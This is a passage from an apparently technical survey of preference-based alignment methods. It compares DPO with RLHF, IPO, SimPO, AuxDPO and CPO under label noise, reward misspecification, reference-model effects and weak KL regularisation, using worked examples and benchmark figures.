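The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and most comparisons involve C, which the reference model almost never gives. The majority love C, like A a little and see no value in B, while a tiny minority value only B. Both A and B usually lose to C, but the minority's votes let B win slightly more often, so B gets a higher fitted reward than A. The KL limit keeps the policy from giving C, so the policy chooses B, although almost everyone prefers A.

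DPO and RLHF share a row because Gölz and colleagues let the policy be any distribution, which makes the two methods equivalent. The shortfall therefore comes from fitting one reward to many people, not from making that reward implicit.

These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in real populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Every simulated choice followed the ratings exactly, a limit in which the theoretical bound is infinite. They measured distortion for whichever group fared worst among several overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. It averaged 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.08 for a method that was given each person's groups. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, better than Nash learning, which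 raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. The study did not test RLHF or DPO, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a prompt.

### Label noise

Some labels are simply mistakes. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive their effect on the implicit reward. Let p be the probability that a correct label favours A over B, and suppose that a fraction ε of labels are reversed at random. The recorded labels favour A with probability

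q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and DPO's best fit puts A ahead by log(q/(1 − q)). With 20% of labels reversed, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57 and a true gap of 3 shrinks to 1.22. The order survives as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, but large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so no single change to β can undo the damage. Mistakes that depend on the answers, such as a tendency to reward confident wording, can also reverse the order.

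Random labelling mistakes do less harm as data grows, at least to the ranking of responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) added Bradley–Terry noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the scaling trend it had found with noiseless labels persisted. Its theory predicts the same trend under noise, but only with more comparisons.

When the dataset is fixed, wrong labels can make the trained model much worse. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, reversed labels at random and compared several noise-resistant variants of DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. One variant, rDPO, won 49% of comparisons when 5% of labels were reversed and 27% when 30% were. Their own method won 67% and 62%, respectively. These figures come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and a test set of 80 prompts.

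Cho and colleagues use the policy's current implicit reward to judge whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie. This avoids a separate check, but an early error in the reward can cause their method to change correct labels, a risk the researchers acknowledge and try to limit. When 20% of labels were reversed, the method gave a reversed pair a higher suspicion score than an unreversed one 73% of the time.

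Qu and colleagues train a small network to weight each pair using the implicit rewards of both answers. With 20% of the TL;DR labels reversed, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and reversed pairs 0.33. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels reversed, the average weights were 0.52 and 0.50, so the implicit rewards hardly helped to identify the reversed pairs.

### Bradley–Terry as a ranking device

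In response to doubts about the psychology behind the Bradley–Terry model, Sun and colleagues argue that a reward only needs to put answers in the right order, not predict how often people choose each one. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, any reward with the correct order gives the same result. Bradley–Terry is then one convenient way to learn an order, and an ordinary classifier can also learn one.

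However, their formal guarantee is weak because it requires the learned order to agree with more than 85% of labels. In their numerical examples, annotators label only 67% to 84% of pairs correctly, so no model could reach 85% agreement on new pairs.

The reply is also weaker for DPO than for an explicit reward model, because DPO's policy depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as their order. The order can also be wrong, as in the two-group example. *AnyRank* (2026), which is about ranking policies by their measured performance, gives a similar case. A policy that scores 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest beats a policy with an average score of 0.85 about 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the first policy higher, although its average is only 0.70, and more data increases the statistical confidence in this wrong ranking.

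The Bradley–Terry model can also describe the labels perfectly while its reward measures something other than human preference. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model is exact whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. An answer's reward is then the log of its probability under the preferred source divided by its probability under the rejected source. The Olmo 3 recipe, which pairs a large model's answers as preferred with a small model's as rejected, meets this condition if the two models write independently. The reward that best explains its labels measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given answer. This reward matches what people want only to the extent that they prefer answers more typical of the large model.

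## What happens when the model cannot represent the true reward

DPO's second premise is that the language model can represent the true reward. The derivation assumes this by treating the policy as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and answer, so that training can change one answer's probability without disturbing the ratio between any two others. Gopalan points out in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that real language models do not work this way. Each parameter affects the probabilities of many answers, so making one polite refusal more likely will usually make similarly worded refusals more likely too, whether or not people want them.

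### The nearest reward the model can express

A reward can be written as a list of scores, one for each answer. A table-like policy can produce any list as its implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. A network can produce only the lists that its parameters reach, which form a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are answers. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels from people who follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO picks the point on this surface that minimises

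Σ n(x, y, y′) × KL(P*(y preferred to y′ | x) ‖ P̂(y preferred to y′ | x))

Here n is the number of times the dataset compares the two answers, and P* and P̂ are the choice probabilities under the true reward and the implicit reward. They describe this as projecting the true reward onto the surface. Unless the true reward already lies on the surface, every reward the model can represent gets some pairs wrong, and the counts n determine which ones.

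If an explicit reward model is too small to represent the true reward, its fit to the preference data is the same kind of compromise. RLHF then trains the policy in a separate step, on answers the policy generates, whereas DPO has no such step, so the compromised fit is the final policy.

### A three-answer reversal

The compromise can leave the policy worse than it was before training. Gopalan and colleagues show this with one prompt and three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ:

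π = (e^θ, e^−θ, 1) / (e^θ + e^−θ + 1)

The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each answer a third of the time. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0), so answer 3 is always midway between the other two. In the true reward, answer 1 is in the middle, so no value of θ can reproduce the true order.

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. People choose answer 1 over answer 3 in 73% of cases, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and DPO matches this by setting βθ = 1. The table shows the result for β = 10, along with the policy RLHF would reach with the true reward.

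| Policy | θ | Answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 |
| DPO | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.968 |
| RLHF | −0.053 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 2.018 |

DPO has lowered the average reward and made the best answer the least likely. The changes are small only because β = 10 keeps the policy close to the reference. At β = 1, the best answer's probability falls to 9% and the average reward to 1.845.

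RLHF moves θ the other way because it maximises the average reward of the policy's own answers. Near θ = 0, raising θ shifts probability from answer 2 to answer 1 and leaves answer 3 almost unchanged. Answer 2 has a reward one point higher than answer 1, so this shift lowers the average reward. RLHF therefore lowers θ until the KL penalty outweighs the gain. The DPO loss would reflect the same drop in average reward only through comparisons that include answer 2, and this dataset has hardly any.

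The result depends on which answers the dataset compares. If nearly all the comparisons were between answers 1 and 2, DPO would set θ to −0.05, almost the same as RLHF. If nearly all were between answers 2 and 3, DPO would set θ to −0.2, which is in the right direction but too far. The average reward would rise to 2.073, but the KL penalty would be 0.132, so the net value would be 1.941, below the reference model's 2.

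This example assumes honest labellers, unlimited labels and exact training. Coverage is also good, since the reference model gives each answer a third of the time. Comparing each pair equally often would prevent the reversal here, but not in general. For example, a reference model with θ = 2 gives the three answers 87%, 2% and 12% of the time. Starting from that model, DPO on balanced data with β = 1 lowers θ to about 1.57, and the average reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87. Most of the probability that answer 1 loses goes to answer 3, because answer 2 starts with so little. The comparison counts that would prevent a reversal depend on the true reward, which the developer doesn't know.

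A larger model would help with this failure, since a policy with a second parameter could produce any reward for three answers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from one that more capacity cannot remove. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each reward gap is then 1, so any reward that fits both pairs must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. If A in fact wins only 73% of the time, no reward fits all three pairs, even though the majority choices still give the order A, B, C.

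Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by adding the log-odds around each triangle of answers, squaring the sum and averaging over triangles. The result is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their upper bound on DPO's excess loss has one term for the limits of the model and one for this mismatch. A bigger network can make the first term as small as desired but does not change the second. An explicit reward model that gives each answer a single score has the same limitation.

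### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, to bring DPO's policy closer to RLHF's. It relies on the fact that when a policy has few parameters, many different rewards produce the same RLHF policy. In the example, as long as the policy stays near the reference, the θ that RLHF produces depends only on the difference between the rewards of answers 1 and 2. Changing answer 3's reward from 1 to 0 would have almost no effect on RLHF, but it would change what DPO learns from comparisons between answers 1 and 3.

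AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of every training answer. The offsets must satisfy

E_ref(δ(x, y) × ∇ log π_ref(y|x)) = 0

which means that adding them to the reward would not change RLHF's first step away from the reference. In the example, this requires answers 1 and 2 to have equal offsets. The true reward then splits into two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

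The first part is the implicit reward of a policy with θ = −0.05 at β = 10, and the second part is a set of offsets. Together they fit every pair exactly, so the counts no longer matter. The offsets only help with training and are not part of the final policy.

AuxDPO improves the policy by no longer treating the log-ratio as the true reward. Its implicit reward in the example, (−0.5, 0.5, 0), ranks answer 3 above answer 1, although people prefer answer 1. The implicit reward of the policy that RLHF finds also ranks these two answers wrongly. So when a model cannot represent the true reward, even the best policy available to it can have an implicit reward that misranks some answers.

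In a simulation of the example, DPO lowered the average reward from 2 to 1.895, while AuxDPO raised it to 2.199. The simulated data had 50 comparisons between answers 1 and 3, and 5 comparisons for each of the other pairs. Gopalan and colleagues also trained three language models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, which contains preferred and rejected answers, and on MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions they turned into pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model before preference training.

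| Model | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.16 | 14.28 | 14.31 | 32.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.25 | 12.52 | 14.11 | 43.27 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11.34 | 22.22 | −8.16 | 18.36 |

When trained on part of each benchmark and tested on the rest, AuxDPO beat DPO by 6 to 11 points. But IPO, a direct method that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, did better than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro with the 1-billion-parameter model, gaining 14.58%. These tests measure ranking accuracy, which compares the answers' probabilities, so they are stronger evidence about the policy than about the implicit reward.

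The difference also appeared in the models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO made it worse at some subjects, such as law, where its accuracy fell from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. But AuxDPO used more memory, about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

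AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of the network, or a small adapter inside it. This fits the explanation that limited capacity causes the problem. However, the method they ran differs from the one they analysed. The condition on the offsets has one equation per parameter, and an 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than training answers, so setting every offset to zero may be the only exact solution. That gives ordinary DPO. For large models, the implementation instead penalises violations within each batch and adds a term that keeps the offsets from vanishing. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence for the method than for the theory behind it.

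### How far the local analysis reaches

The guarantee for AuxDPO relies on an approximation near the reference model that treats the implicit reward as linear in the parameters and the KL penalty as quadratic. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the errors become as small as desired once β is large enough, but how large β must be depends on the network, and they do not estimate this for a real network.

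In the three-answer example, the approximation works well at β = 10, where it puts RLHF's optimum at θ = −0.050, compared with the exact value of −0.053. At β = 1, it gives −0.5, but the exact optimum is about −1.0. The approximate policy then has an average reward of 2.20, compared with 2.42 for the exact one. Developers often choose values of β below 1, so AuxDPO's guarantee may not cover the models they train.

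The reversal does not require a large β, because the implicit rewards in the example are exactly linear in θ. At β = 0.1, DPO almost always produces answer 1, for an average reward of about 2, while RLHF almost always produces answer 2, for an average reward of nearly 3.

The example is artificial, with a single parameter and very lopsided data. It proves that DPO can fail in this way, but not that large networks often do. A network with more parameters than training pairs can often fit all the pairs without a trade-off between them. Its errors would then be in how it ranks answers that were not in the training data.

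### When the reward model is the poorer one

The comparison so far has favoured RLHF by giving it the true reward. If RLHF instead had to learn its reward from the same data as DPO, with a reward model that could only produce rewards of the form (c, −c, 0), it would learn the same wrong reward and its policy would be just as bad.

In practice the reward model may be more limited than the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 OpenAI system in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters was used to train a policy with 175 billion. The paper compares RLHF with DPO under unlimited data and exact training, and scores each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

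| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the true optimum? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either |

One example covers both middle rows. Answers 1 and 2 have a true reward of 1, and answer 3 has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, and β = 0.1. One of the two models must score answer 3 midway between answers 1 and 2. Its best fit to the labels gives all three answers the same score. Raising answer 1 above answer 3 would push answer 2 below answer 3, which worsens the fit to one comparison as much as it improves the fit to the other. It would also contradict the tie between answers 1 and 2.

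If the restriction applies to the policy, DPO stays at the reference policy, with a net value of 0.67. RLHF has the true reward and can give up one good answer for the other. It produces one of them, either answer 1 or answer 2, almost every time and reaches a net value of about 0.89.

If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, DPO does better than RLHF. The reward model gives every answer the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and stays at 0.67. DPO's policy can represent any distribution, so it learns the true reward from the same labels, splits its answers between the two good ones and reaches 0.96. DPO trains the policy directly on people's choices, whereas the policy in RLHF misses whatever the reward model fails to learn about them.

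When neither the policy nor the reward model can represent the true reward, having the richer model does not guarantee a better result. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, the policy can express more rewards than the reward model, yet RLHF scores higher than DPO, 0.73 to 0.67, because the only reward it can learn is wrong but happens to favour a good answer. In another, the reward model is richer, yet DPO does better because RLHF learns a reward twice the true one, which pushes the policy too far. The margin in that case is only about 0.000005, so it serves as a counterexample but does not show a practical advantage for DPO.

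Online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy, changes the weights in the projection. Shi and colleagues find numerically that this can produce a better policy than either RLHF or offline DPO when both models have the same limits. But they also give a case where only the policy is limited and online DPO ends at the same inferior policy as offline DPO, so better-chosen comparisons cannot always make up for a reward that the policy is unable to express.

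Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using another trained model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weakened, but worse when only the reward model was. RLHF also did worse when both were weakened, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak.

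The same reasoning may explain conflicting results in earlier work. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper partly because that paper's reward model, built from GPT-2 Large, was relatively weak. They also cite later studies in which RLHF did better once it had a good reward model.

### Learning from a limited number of pairs

With finite data, the methods can differ even if both models can represent the right answer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) hypothesises that, for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one. A reward model can then find a simple rule from fewer examples, and the rule narrows the search for a policy. This would explain why learning a policy directly can take more data, even when every reward corresponds to exactly one policy and there are therefore as many candidate policies as rewards.

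Shi and colleagues give a reason the policy's task is harder. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for the first token must reflect the reward of every continuation, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write it. Even if the true reward depends on only a few features of the text, this weighted combination can depend on nearly all of the text's features.

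They prove the consequence for a task with two-token answers. The text has d features, of which only k affect the reward of the first token, and there are n labelled pairs. The error is the average squared mistake in the reward gaps between the paired answers. Ignoring constants and minor factors, the bounds are:

Explicit reward model: error at most √(k log d / n)

DPO: error at least d/n

With 10,000 features, 10 relevant ones and 100,000 pairs, these bounds come to 0.03 and 0.10. The reward model achieves its bound with an estimator that favours rules with few features, which suits this reward but not the policy DPO has to learn. The theorem also assumes that the second token's part of the reward is already known.

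The advantage holds only for a certain range of dataset sizes. DPO's bound falls faster as n grows, and in this example the two bounds meet at about 1.1 million pairs. Beyond that, the theorem does not show that either method is more accurate. Shi and colleagues find no difference in the amount of data the two methods would require if the policy chose the whole answer in one step and the rewards and log-probabilities were linear in the same features.

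Their experiment on this point used between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer. They trained the same GPT-2 Large model either with DPO or as an explicit reward model. On both kinds of label, the explicit reward model did better than DPO as the number of pairs shrank.

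## Why an answer can have the higher reward and the lower probability

DPO's fourth premise is that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is the behaviour people want. This can fail because the implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, not how likely the answer now is. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer y+ a probability of 0.01 and the rejected answer y− a probability of 0.20, and training moves them to 0.02 and 0.10. The log-ratio is log 2 for y+ and −log 2 for y−, so the implicit reward of y+ is higher by β log 4 ≈ 1.39β. This pair would count as correct in a test of the implicit reward, but the model still produces y− five times as often as y+.

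### The condition on the reference model

Dividing the closed-form optimum for one answer by that for the other gives

π*(y+|x)/π*(y−|x) = π_ref(y+|x)/π_ref(y−|x) × exp((r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))/β)

The optimal policy therefore favours y+ only if

r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) > β log(π_ref(y−|x)/π_ref(y+|x))

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.30 at β = 0.1, which corresponds to people choosing y+ 57% of the time. At β = 1 it is 3.0, which corresponds to 95%. If people choose y+ only 53.5% of the time, the true gap is 0.139 and the optimal ratio at β = 0.1 is one to five, so the trained policy in the example would have the ratio that RLHF aims for.

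The reference model's log-probabilities for real answers can differ far more than this. Chen and colleagues describe a pair of answers from HH-RLHF to a user who says they will check a VPN service's reviews. The preferred answer is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-probability for the short reply is 458 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give the paragraph the higher probability only if people chose the short reply less than once in 10¹⁹ comparisons.

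### What tuned models score

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, on AlpacaFarm pairs that four people had each judged. Four models trained with DPO or RLHF scored between 40% and 42%, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because preferred answers are usually longer, which lowers their probability. When the researchers averaged the log-probability over tokens, the scores rose to 53% or 54%. DPO itself had made little difference, with Zephyr 7B's unaveraged score going from 41.5% to 42.1%.

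They also estimated the score that perfect training would reach, by putting the raters' votes into the formula for the optimal ratio. For Zephyr, this score ranged from 90% to 100% over five values of β between 0.01 and 10, with a median of 99%. The lower end looks too high. At β = 10, a unanimous vote, which they treat as odds of about 1,000 to 1, only doubles the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. The reference model orders about 42% of pairs correctly, so a score of 90% would require that, in most of the wrongly ordered pairs, the two answers' probabilities were within a factor of two of each other. That is implausible for answers of ordinary length.

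At β = 0.1, a unanimous vote multiplies the ratio by about 10³⁰, and a three-to-one vote multiplies it by 59,000. A model at the exact optimum would therefore get many pairs right that the tuned models still get wrong, even if it is uncertain how far they fall short.

Chen and colleagues saw the same shortfall while training Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF. When the validation loss reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly through wider margins on pairs that were already in the right order. They prove that the order of a pair becomes correct only when its loss falls to

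−log σ(β log(π_ref(y−|x)/π_ref(y+|x)))

In the example at β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.55. If the reference's log-probabilities for the two answers differed by 100, the loss would have to fall to 0.00005.

### Do DPO and RLHF have different objectives?

Yang and colleagues call a policy undesirable if it makes y+ more likely relative to y− than the reference does, but still gives y− the higher probability. The policy in the example is undesirable in this sense. Their main theorem is that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the reference model meets the condition above for every pair in the data.

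The "only if" half of the proof starts from RLHF's optimum, slightly raises the probability of y+ relative to y−, and shows that the DPO loss falls. This step assumes that every label favours y+. But under that assumption the loss would also fall when the reference model meets the condition, so the argument would prove that DPO and RLHF never agree. The "if" half instead assumes that the labels follow Bradley–Terry proportions, with some favouring y−.

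The difference between DPO and RLHF disappears when the labels keep those proportions throughout. If 53.5% of labels favour y+ in the example, the average DPO loss at β = 0.1 is 0.6908 when the model gives y− five times as often as y+, and 0.6940 when it gives both equally often. The one-to-five ratio therefore scores better under DPO, as it does under RLHF. Yang and colleagues accept in their appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid for any reference model. DPO and RLHF diverge because each pair has only one label, which leaves DPO without a finite optimum whatever the reference model.

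*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives the DPO loss from a problem whose KL term covers only the answers in the dataset, whereas RLHF's KL term covers every answer. This is a separate reason to say that the two objectives differ, and it does not depend on which answer in a pair the reference model gives the higher probability.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck among the undesirable policies because its gradient weakens as the two probabilities approach each other. The gradient's weight on a pair starts at 0.5. In the example, it would still be 0.43 when the probabilities became equal, so the weakening would hardly hinder training. If the reference's log-probabilities differed by 50, the weight at that point would be 0.007, and training could well stall on pairs that the reference misorders this badly.

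Such pairs are common. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs failed the condition. Their estimate uses an average reward gap of only 0.02, which would mean that people chose the preferred answer 50.5% of the time. Stronger preferences would reduce the failures, but many would remain, because the difference between the reference's log-probabilities for the two answers had a standard deviation of 47, and even a reward gap of 3 shifts that difference by only 30 in the optimal policy.

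### Forcing the preferred answer ahead

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), makes the implicit reward of y+ lead by an extra margin:

γ × (1/π_ref(y+|x) + 1/π_ref(y−|x))

The coefficient γ sets its strength. In the example with a true gap of 0.139, any γ above about 0.0015 makes y+ the more probable answer at the optimum. The implicit reward gap is then at least 0.30, which implies that people choose y+ at least 57% of the time, when the real figure is 53.5%. CPO corrects the order of the probabilities by making the reward less faithful to the strength of the preference. The formula also needs rescaling for ordinary answers, because the inverse probability of a 200-token answer can be around 10⁶⁰.

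Yang and colleagues tested CPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-corrected win rate was 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO. The difference was much larger when they first degraded the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then scored between 15.5% and 17.2%, and CPO between 24.3% and 27.6%.

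This fits their explanation, but the problem they identify can't account for all of CPO's advantage. They also ran DPO with the reference's log-probability difference clipped so that it never favoured y−, which removes the same problem. This version scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge.

### The case for keeping the reference's preferences

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the reference model's ranking of two answers unless people's preference is strong enough to outweigh it. If 53.5% of votes go to y+ and the policy still gives y− the higher probability, that is the result the developer asked for by choosing that β.

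Comparing the probabilities of two particular texts can also mislead. The paragraph of VPN advice is improbable mainly because there are so many ways to write such a paragraph, and nobody needs the model to produce that exact wording more often than "You're welcome." Suppose a model has 1,000 equally good ways to answer a question, each with probability 0.0005, and one bad answer with probability 0.1. Each good answer is less probable than the bad one, so the ranking accuracy is zero, even though the model gives a good answer five times as often as the bad one.

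This defence is weaker when a question has only a few short answers. If y+ is the right date and y− is a common misconception, a reference model that gives y− twenty times the probability of y+ is wrong, and the penalty preserves that error as well as the model's fluency. Yang and colleagues argue that RLHF at least lets the developer diagnose the conflict, while DPO's loss curve doesn't show it. But DPO computes both answers' log-probabilities at every step, so a developer can compare them directly.

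### Scoring answers without a reference

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model altogether. Their implicit reward is the average log-probability per token:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) × log π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss also asks y+ to lead by a fixed target margin. They wanted the reward to match the likelihood that guides generation. Among training pairs that DPO's reward ordered correctly, almost half were in the wrong order by average log-probability.

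SimPO closes that gap by construction, but its reward is based on the average log-probability per token, which differs from the probability that a model will produce the whole answer. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.6 has a higher SimPO reward than a 3-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5, yet ordinary sampling produces the short answer about 2 × 10²¹ times as often. Averaging is still necessary in practice. Without it, a Mistral 7B model trained with SimPO began to write long, repetitive text, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

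DPO scored 15.1% in the same setting. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO. Yang and colleagues later used a model of the same name and found a difference of less than one point between the two methods. SimPO also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%. As the target margin increased, reward accuracy kept improving, but the win rate rose and then fell.

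SimPO drops the link to the KL-penalised objective, so nothing in its loss explicitly keeps the policy close to the reference. Meng and colleagues warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. They did not see this with careful tuning, and they credit a small learning rate and varied data for keeping the policy fairly close to its starting point.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse the reward β log π(y|x), which has no reference and no averaging. They prove that it corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. This is the same as using a reference that gives every answer equal probability. In the example, the optimal policy would give y+ four times as often as y−. But such a reference also gives gibberish the same probability as fluent text,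 and a model rarely learns the difference from preference labels.

In their experiment, this reward produced answers averaging 745 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO. Its ranking accuracy was higher (69.7% against 60.5%), but its AlpacaEval 2 score was lower (12.8 against 16.3).

### How the choice of reference changes the reward

The implicit reward depends on both the policy and the reference model, so changing the reference can reverse how it ranks two answers, even if the policy stays the same. In the example, the policy gives y+ and y− probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10. If the reference gives them 0.03 and 0.05, the policy has lowered the probability of y+ and raised that of y−, so the implicit reward of y− is higher by 1.10β. Anyone who wants to use a DPO model as a reward model therefore also needs its original reference.

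Liu and colleagues first kept the reference fixed and varied β, training a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback.

| β | Pairs ordered correctly by the reward | Pairs ordered correctly by probability | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
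| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

As β falls, the reward's accuracy hardly changes, while the accuracy of the probabilities rises by about 21 points, as the condition on the reference would suggest. However, the model whose probabilities order the most pairs correctly has the lowest score of the five trained models. With Tülu 2 7B, β = 0.005 gave a probability accuracy of 68%, but the model's output had degenerated. Ordering more pairs correctly is therefore a poor reason by itself to loosen the penalty.

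Replacing the reference with a stronger model raised some scores and lowered others. The Mistral model's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, but fell to 15.37 with the much stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For Tülu 2, which derives from Llama 2, the Llama reference raised the best score from 10.46 to 11.17, and the Mistral reference lowered it to 7.85, below the model's score before DPO.

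Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only when it resembles the model being trained, perhaps because the two share an architecture or pretraining data. With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model served as its own reference. Staying close to the reference does less harm when the reference is good. Even so, the best Mistral result only matched its reference, which scored 20.55 on its own.

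## What the KL penalty controls in offline training

DPO's third premise is that the labelled pairs cover the relevant answers, including those the trained policy will give. This premise is important because DPO on a fixed dataset never samples from the policy, so it never computes the KL penalty that appears in its derivation. Its loss contains only the penalty's coefficient, β.

For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, let h be the amount by which training has changed the log of the ratio between their probabilities:

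h(y, y′) = log(π(y|x)/π(y′|x)) − log(π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x))

The DPO loss on a labelled pair is −log σ(β h(y+, y−)), where h is the change in the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities relative to the reference model. Training starts at h = 0. If 73% of labels favour one answer over the other, the average loss is lowest at βh = 1, so the best h is 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1. β therefore sets how far the ratio between two labelled answers should move, but does not directly limit how far the policy moves on any other answer.

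### When one answer always wins

Even within a labelled pair, β can lose its effect. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people always choose the first of two answers. The best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, so the optimal policy never gives the second answer, however large β is.

Few preferences are that uniform across a population, but small samples often make them look so. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and three people label the pair, all three will choose that answer 51% of the time. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong et al., 2025) shows that the policies that minimise the DPO loss on such data do not depend on the reference model, for any β.

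For an explicit reward model trained on the same labels, the best-fitting reward gap is also infinite. But Azar and colleagues observe that reward models in practice underfit such labels, partly because developers regularise them, so the gaps stay finite. If the fitted gap is 5, RLHF at β = 10 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by only 1.65. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise attributes DPO's weak regularisation to the removal of the separate reward model. A developer using DPO can stop training early, but has no separate reward model to regularise.

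Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with an answer's chance of beating another answer drawn from the data. This chance is never above 1, so the KL penalty always counts for something. The loss on a labelled pair is

(h(y+, y−) − 1/(2β))²

The target comes from using each label twice, once with the pair in each order. The pair counts as a win in one order, where h should be 1/β, and as a defeat in the other, where h should be 0. The squared error is lowest halfway between these values, at 1/(2β). If h overshoots this target, the squared loss pulls it back, which the DPO loss never does on a pair with a single label.

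When labels conflict, the best value of βh depends on the share that favour y:

| Share of labels favouring y | Best βh under DPO | Best βh under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.499 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.5 |

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and people always prefer the first. IPO gives the first answer 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's optimum gives it 100% of the time at both settings.

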